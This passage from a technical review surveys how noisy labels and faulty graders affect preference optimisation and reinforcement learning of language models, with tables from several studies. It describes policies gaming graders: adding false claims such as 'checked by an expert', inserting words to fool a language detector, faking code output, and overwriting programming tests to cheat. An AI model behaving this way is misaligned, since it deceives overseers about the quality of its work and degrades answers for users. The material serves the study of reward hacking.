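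A real grader's errors can also be easier to handle than random flips. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong in 46% of comparisons, but the controller trained on its preferences reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with random flips at the same rate. Most of the mistakes were on pairs in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle, so a wrong preference mattered little. A controller trained on the preferences of a larger model, which was wrong only 7% of the time, did worse than one trained with random flips (−158 compared with −22), although that result comes from a single run.

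### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Some methods try to work out which individual preferences are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published one in October 2026. Their method gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the observed label matches the true preference. A weight of 1 trusts the label, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then lowers the weights of labels that strongly contradict the model, trains again with the new weights, and repeats both steps.

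Even a perfect model can't identify every flipped label when each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues prove that, if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the chance of misjudging whether it was flipped is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. For a pair on which 90% of honest labels would agree, this minimum is 10%.

The method's starting point is a bigger problem for cue-driven errors. In the grading example, ordinary DPO learns to prefer the worse answer with 90% probability, so the labels that contradict the model are the correct ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips tied to features can lead the first fit to a wrong solution even when only a minority of labels are wrong, and that their method then stays close to it.

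They measured the effect in simulations where the true preference was a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features. In one set of tests, they concentrated the flips on pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the angle between the learned and true weights when the features had skewed distributions. An angle of 0° means the weights agree perfectly, and 90° means they are unrelated.

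| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 15.9° | 13.9° | 8.8° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 24.5° | 21.5° | 8.8° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 37.1° | 35.8° | 8.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.2° | 58.6° | 8.8° |

Averaged over the four flip rates, Reliability-Weighted DPO reduced the angle from 33.9° to 32.4°, closing about 6% of the gap to clean labels, while robust DPO closed none of it. Both methods did more to restore the strength of the preferences than their direction. On a measure that counts errors in both, the average error was 0.67 with ordinary DPO, 0.56 with robust DPO and 0.53 with Reliability-Weighted DPO, compared with 0.17 when the labels were clean.

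These flips are milder in one respect than those in the grading example, where the line always favours the answer that contains it. Here, a high value of the nuisance feature made a label more likely to be wrong whichever answer was better. When the features had symmetric distributions, these flips did not bias the learned direction.

The method did much better when the flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. When 5% or 10% of all labels were flipped, all on the clearest pairs, it flagged 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the correct labels. The angle fell from 8.6° to 5.3°, compared with 4.5° for clean labels. This noise is also instance-dependent, but most labels on clear pairs were still correct, so the first fit was good enough to reveal the flips.

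Reliability-Weighted DPO also worked well with random flips in a language model. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons and scored its answers against those of a model trained on clean labels with ordinary DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, the fine-tuned model won 55% of the time when trained with Reliability-Weighted DPO, 40% with robust DPO and 35% with ordinary DPO. They did not test a language model with flips tied to a feature.

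### A flip rate for each item

Correction works in the grading example if it uses the right rates for the right answers. With the line, the false-pass rate is 90% and the false-fail rate is 2%, so the corrected probability for a wrong answer is

(0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90 − 0.02) = 0

The small divisor, 0.08, makes the result sensitive to errors. If the designer mistakenly puts the false-pass rate below 82%, the corrected model still accepts these answers. Even with the exact rates, if a certain kind of wrong answer has only ten labels, there is a 35% chance that all ten are passes, and the correction then treats the answer as right. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) concludes more generally that loss correction is likely to help on items that occur often in the data but fails with substantial probability on rare ones.

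Flipping-Aware DPO, or FA-DPO, the method that *When Human Preferences Flip* introduced in December 2025, estimates a flip rate ε(x) for each pair. A small logistic model predicts the rate from the lengths of the answers, how probable the language model finds them, and the gap between their scores. Training minimises

−ln[(1 − ε(x)) · p + ε(x) · (1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability for the observed preference. This is forward correction with a separate rate for each pair. Training alternates between the flip model and the language model, after a warm-up in which the flip model learns first from the language model's early judgments.

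The researchers tested FA-DPO on flips that a similar logistic model generated. The model flipped every pair with a predicted flip rate above 80%, so the wrong labels followed a strict pattern. To imitate imperfect knowledge of the noise, the researchers gave FA-DPO only the length features. The table shows the share of clean test pairs that a billion-parameter model ranked correctly.

| Data set, labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
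|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO had the best results of any method here on errors that follow a pattern. It lost almost no accuracy even when 40% of labels were wrong, whereas robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at that rate. The quality of the model's own answers improved less on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's answers beat the starting model's in 69.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO.

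The paper proves that if the estimated flip rates are accurate, FA-DPO recovers the preferences it would learn from clean labels. But the labels on one kind of pair can't establish those rates, as in the example of two worlds with identical labels. FA-DPO can estimate the rates correctly only if the language model has learned from other pairs which answer is better, and if the flip model's features mark the pairs with wrong labels.

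The published features have another limitation because they describe the two answers together, for example by their average length and the size of the difference in length, and so stay the same if the answers swap places. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are often wrong when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the grader favours the longer answer. Suppose a feature records only that one of the answers contains the line. The grader is wrong 90% of the time when the line is on the worse answer and 2% of the time when it is on the better one, but FA-DPO has to use the same flip rate for both. At the average rate of 46%, training pushes the model's probability that the answer with the line is better towards 100% in both cases.

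Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, also estimate one error rate per item, for tasks with two labels. They need only one number per item instead of a matrix because they assume that an item's error rate depends on its features and not on its true label. Given the correct rates, their method makes the risk on noisy labels equivalent to the risk on clean ones. They report that it generalised well on image, audio and tabular data.

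Menon and colleagues showed that noise of this kind does no lasting harm to a flexible classifier, even without correction, if every rate is below one half. Correction can still help when data are limited or the model is simple, and in principle it can handle rates above one half. One rate per item is also enough for the grading example if the features determine whether an answer is right. The rate is then 90% for wrong answers with the line and 2% for right ones. But the designer can't assign those rates without already knowing which answers with the line are wrong.

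*Confidence Scores Make Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning Possible* adds outside information, a confidence score for each label. A designer can use these scores to estimate each item's flip rates approximately and then apply forward correction. This helps only if confidence is low where the labels are wrong. Lukassen and colleagues' tests suggest that this condition often fails for cues, since an emotional tone reversed about half of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability above 0.9.

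Knowing the type of error can be enough, even without knowing its exact rate. Li and colleagues tested this by assuming the designer knows the teacher errs on similar movement sequences. If 30% of labels were wrong, they trained on the 70% of pairs that were least similar. This consistently beat RIME alone on Walker. When 30% or 40% of labels were wrong, training on only the least similar half of the pairs also helped.

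### What trusted labels add

A designer can find a cue-driven error with a small number of trusted labels from a more careful grader, who judges the answers with the line removed. In the grading example, the original grader passes 188 answers that contain the line, and 90 of them are wrong. About 48% of these passes are errors, compared with 5% of passes on answers without the line.

If the designer re-grades 30 passed answers that contain the line, about 14 will be wrong (between 9 and 20 about 95% of the time). Among 30 passed answers without the line, only one or two will be wrong. Thirty answers drawn at random from the whole data set would reveal the problem less clearly, since they would contain about four grading errors.

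A designer who does not suspect the line in advance could still find the pattern by re-grading 100 passed answers of all kinds and comparing the wrong ones with the right ones. About 19 would be wrong, and the line would appear in about 15 of these but in only about 17 of the 81 right answers. Oyen and colleagues similarly suggest looking for the regions of a data set where labels tend to be wrong and concentrating the cleaning there.

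Trusted labels are also useful for choosing between training methods. A model that has learned the cue scores higher than a perfect one when both are judged against the original grader's verdicts. On 100 trusted labels, it makes about 10 errors and the perfect model makes none. Luo and colleagues set aside 20% of the comparisons, with clean labels, to tune every method in their simulations. A designer who has only noisy labels would have to tune on those, and might do worse than their results suggest.

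Removing the error takes more re-grading than finding it. If the designer re-grades 30 answers and corrects the 14 wrong labels, wrong answers with the line still have 76 passes and 24 fails, and the model still learns to pass them. Passes remain the majority until about 86 answers have been re-graded. Re-grading all 188 passed answers with the line would remove 90 of the 132 errors and leave 4.2% of the data set's labels wrong, none of them in a pattern that reverses the usual verdict.

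Discarding the labels on all 200 answers with the line takes less work. The remaining 800 labels contain only random errors, at a rate of 5%, so the model won't learn from them to favour the line or to ignore it. The designer would still need some trusted labels on answers with the line to check how the model treats them.

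## What happens when a policy is trained against the grader

A policy writes its own answers, so the share containing a cue can change during training. If answers with a cue earn more reward, training makes the cue more common, and the grader's error rate rises even though the grader has not changed. Random errors don't have this effect, because nothing the policy writes makes them more likely.

### Random errors shrink the signal

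Group-relative training compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same prompt. Suppose a share a of the policy's answers to a prompt are right, and the grader's errors are class-conditional with false-pass rate α and false-fail rate β. A right answer earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one earns α, so the average reward is

a · (1 − β) + (1 − a) · α = α + J · a, with J = 1 − α − β

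J is called Youden's J. It is the grader's pass rate on right answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones. Subtracting the average reward from the reward for each kind of answer gives

right answers: (1 − β) − (α + J · a) = J · (1 − a)

wrong answers: α − (α + J · a) = −J · a

With a perfect grader, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − a and −a. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J and leave its direction unchanged as long as J is positive. J is 0.736 for both the symmetric and the class-conditional graders in the grading example.

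Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that this makes the gap between right and wrong answers J/σ. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows towards one if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning. They conclude that random errors with a positive J change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, and that training takes roughly twice as long if J is 0.5.

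The factor of two is only a rough guide. According to the same equations, the error rate late in training is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps if the grader never marks a right answer wrong, but only to the number of steps if it sometimes does. In the second case, halving the error rate takes twice as many steps instead of 1.4 times as many. Gupta and Joshi also point out that, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training settles at an error rate that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

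### The expert line as a strategy

Suppose the cue-driven grader from the grading example scores a policy that is right 40% of the time and can either add or omit the line "checked by an expert".

| | Never adds the line | Always adds the line |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41 | 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.93 |
| Reward if every answer were right | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| J | 0.90 | 0.08 |
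| Wrong verdicts | 5% | 55% |
| Groups of four answers with identical verdicts | 15% | 75% |

Adding the line raises the reward by 0.52. Answering every question correctly would raise it by 0.54, but that is far harder to learn than writing one short line. For a policy that answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, the line adds 0.85 − 0.82a to the average reward. The increase is still 0.03 when every answer is correct, so the policy never gains by dropping the line.

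Once every answer contains the line, being right every time would raise the reward only from 0.93 to 0.98. J falls to about an eleventh of its earlier value but is still positive, so in theory the policy keeps learning, but slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation makes up for part of the drop, since J/σ falls only to about a sixth of its earlier value. However, in three quarters of groups of four, all the answers now pass, and a group with identical rewards provides no signal.

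A test of the grader before training would not reveal this. If a fifth of the policy's answers contain the line before training, the grader misjudges about 15% of the answers and its J is 0.736, the same as the class-conditional grader's. J predicts the result of training only if it stays constant while the answers change.

### How many random flips a policy tolerates

Experiments with random flips mostly agree with the theory about the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards from unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the final scores differed. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with correct rewards. At a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

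Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training tolerated more noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and, for a random share of the questions, reversed the rewards for all four answers. On MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with 40% of questions reversed. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero on average.

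The grader rewards every wrong answer to a reversed question and no right one. But the reversed questions have no feature in common, so habits that produce right answers still earn more reward across all questions. Lv and colleagues expected flips of single answers to matter even less. Gupta and Joshi cite contrary evidence from Plesner and colleagues, who found that flipping 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2 points.

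Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that the small loss at 40% is weak evidence of learning from a bad grader. They rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers. The same model still reached 70.2% on MATH-500, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for the final answer. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore did not depend on rewards that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that training mainly brought out reasoning skills the model already had.

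Models without those skills tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues used reward models with different accuracies instead of adding flips. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons. A policy trained with a 65% accurate model was clearly worse.

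### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random grading errors with errors tied to a feature of the answer. In their task, the policy adds and subtracts several decimal numbers. A program can check the result exactly, so the researchers controlled every grading error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The table gives the share of correct answers to new questions.

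| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
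| Passes any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false fails tied to formatting mostly delayed learning. A policy can avoid the format the grader rejects and then learn from correct verdicts. This worked even when the grader rejected every right answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive words. "Delayed" may understate the harm in some OLMo results, since two of its scores were still 9 to 14 points below the score with an error-free grader after 500 steps.

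False passes tied to a feature did much more damage. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Nearly all answers then received the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Accuracy also plateaued when the feature was the word "Certainly", which left the reasoning intact. When the feature was "python", it came with made-up code output that made accuracy collapse.

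The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, which halved the accepted range. This grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained against it were less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

The pattern held for three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3.

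### Which cues a policy learns

To find out why some cues are more harmful than others, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the cue. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. They also measured each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect grader would give to answers containing it. A positive value means these answers are right more often than other answers to the same questions.

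| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning. Common phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative advantage usually disappeared and did little harm.

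The phrase can disappear even though an answer containing it always passes, because training also strengthens whatever right answers have in common. If right answers seldom contain the phrase, it can become rarer before it has been rewarded much. The phrase also adds less reward as the policy becomes more accurate. In the grading example, the expert line adds 0.52 to the reward of a policy that is right 40% of the time, but only 0.07 to that of one that is right 95% of the time.

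The expert line initially appears in a fifth of answers. Its conditional advantage is zero because right and wrong answers contain it equally often, and it doesn't interfere with reasoning. The closest match in these experiments is "Certainly", so a plateau is more likely than a collapse.

For a policy to exploit a cue, the cue also has to be reliable and the policy has to be able to produce it. When "python" produced a false pass only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the word. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it. Rewarding answers of a certain length usually caused only a delay, because most length ranges were hard for the policy to hit.

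### Injected biases in open-ended tasks

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested cues on tasks without a single correct answer. They built an environment called CHERRL and trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions from the VerInstruct data set and to answer health questions from HealthBench. A judge model scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as good wishes or self-praise.

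Recording the two parts of the reward separately showed when the policy began to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues set the onset at the step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed a threshold. They tried several thresholds and used the most frequent result. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, by dividing the odds of the feature among answers that scored above 0.5 on the rubric by its odds among the rest.

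| Data set | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Good wishes | None | – |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Rigid layout | None | – |

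Within each data set, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that policies more readily pick up cues that accompany right answers. With only three onsets per data set, this order would occur in both by chance one time in 36.

In two of the eight settings, the policy did not exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not discover the reward because good wishes are too rare in answers to VerInstruct and rigid layouts are too rare in health advice. They did not test whether longer training would lead to exploitation.

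A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation. With the bonus raised from 0.3 to 1.0, exploitation of specific words on HealthBench began at step 70 instead of step 133. But the size of the bonus barely affected how quickly the rigid layout spread on VerInstruct once the policy had begun to use it. The limit there seems to be the model's ability to produce the layout, since Qwen3-4B did so in only 66% of attempts when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

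Exploiting a bonus made the models worse at their tasks than training without one. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with a bonus it exploited. On HealthBench, the score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It was 43 to 44 with bonuses for good wishes or specific words, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

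This bonus is milder than the expert line in one respect, because it adds the same amount to good and bad answers. Once every answer earns it, it cancels out of the group comparison, and differences in quality still affect the reward. The expert line almost guarantees a pass, which hides most of those differences.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed a similar divergence without adding a bias. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the same grader and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The training grader's score kept rising, to 72%, while the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

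A constant bias in either grader could not make one score rise while the other falls. But the stronger grader's errors might also have changed with the answers, so the experiment does not measure exactly how much quality declined. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly leaving out part of each rubric at every step. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

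### Errors the policy cannot trigger

Some false passes depend on the task rather than on anything the policy can add to its answers. For example, if one task's unit tests miss certain bugs, a policy may earn reward for a faulty program on that task, but it cannot exploit that gap on other tasks.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied leaky tests without adding artificial errors. In all three families of training runs, false passes persisted but did not become more common, and accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

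The average hides large differences between tasks. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that an audit could identify before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of these false passes.

False fails that the policy can't avoid also limit learning. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, those questions provide no signal, and the policy can improve on that subject only through what it learns elsewhere.

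### Wrong answer keys

An incorrect answer key is more harmful because it can reward a mistake the policy already tends to make. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose keys were the model's own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had used the same keys and found that even wrong ones improved the model considerably. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right and removed them, leaving 12,769 problems.

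Training on only wrong answer keys gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, depending on the benchmark. This was no better than rewarding any answer in the required format. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Youden's J helps explain the damage. On a question with a wrong key, the grader fails every right answer, so β is 1. It passes only the wrong answers that match the key, so α is their share of all wrong answers, and J = 1 − α − β = −α. The more often the policy makes the mistake in the key, the more strongly training pushes it towards it. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones, and that the model's answers became less varied.

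When the keys were random numbers, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, even though hardly any answer matches such keys and J is close to zero. By this reasoning, a J near zero should mean almost no harm, so J does not account for everything that happens when rewards are very rare.

Zhu and Kang measured a loss similar to the one Lv and colleagues found, although Zhu and Kang present their results as refuting the claim that policies tolerate noise. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, accuracy on MATH-500 was about 3 points lower with half of the keys wrong than with correct keys. Lv and colleagues found a loss of about 4 points when they reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differ. Reversing the rewards for a question is also a more severe error than using a wrong key, because it rewards every wrong answer instead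 of just one.

Real annotation errors caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

### Correcting the reward

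Loss correction has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, which replaces an observed reward r̃ of 0 or 1 with

(r̃ − α) / (1 − α − β)

whose average equals the true reward when errors are class-conditional. The correction has to come after the rewards have been compared and rescaled within a group, because subtracting a constant and dividing by another would otherwise cancel out. Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

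Gupta and Joshi report benefits when the noise fits the assumption reasonably well. One method uses only the false-fail rate, which a designer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier model. When false fails were tied to format, it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

Zhu and Kang tested the same kind of correction on a data set with half of the keys wrong. Even with the true error rates, it did no better than ordinary training. The correction uses one pair of rates for every question, but J is 1 on questions with correct keys and negative on the others. Rescaling all the rewards by the same amount can't reverse the signal on only the questions with wrong keys.

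In the grading example, correcting with the average rates would make the problem worse. The expert line raises a wrong answer's average reward by 0.85 before correction and by 0.85/0.736 = 1.15 after it. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against false passes that a policy can learn to trigger.

### Alternating with a true verifier

Even infrequent access to correct verdicts helps. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with an exact one at regular intervals during training. Using the exact grader once every 10 steps let the policy make most of the progress that a plateau would have prevented, though it took longer. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the exact grader every second step.

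In most cases the policies kept using the cue and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which passes both graders. The faulty grader then passed every answer and gave no signal, so further learning came from the steps with the exact grader. A policy trained this way may answer well and still falsely claim that an expert checked its work.

Getting a correct verdict takes almost no effort in the arithmetic task. For medical advice, it might require a specialist to grade several answers to the same question, since the training signal comes from comparing those answers.

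### Models and tasks in these studies

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Few policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks are mathematical. Several of the main results, including those from CHERRL, come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The survey covers work up to September 2026 and found no studies that train a model on long agentic tasks with faulty verification.

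Studies that rely on Qwen may overstate how well policies tolerate noise. In one study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but Qwen may have seen the benchmark before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

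Qwen models may also find faulty rewards more easily than other models. In another study, researchers first trained six models on examples, about 1% of which showed cheating on programming tests, and then used reinforcement learning with tests that the models could overwrite. Two models, both Qwen, began cheating within 100 steps, and their real accuracy collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.
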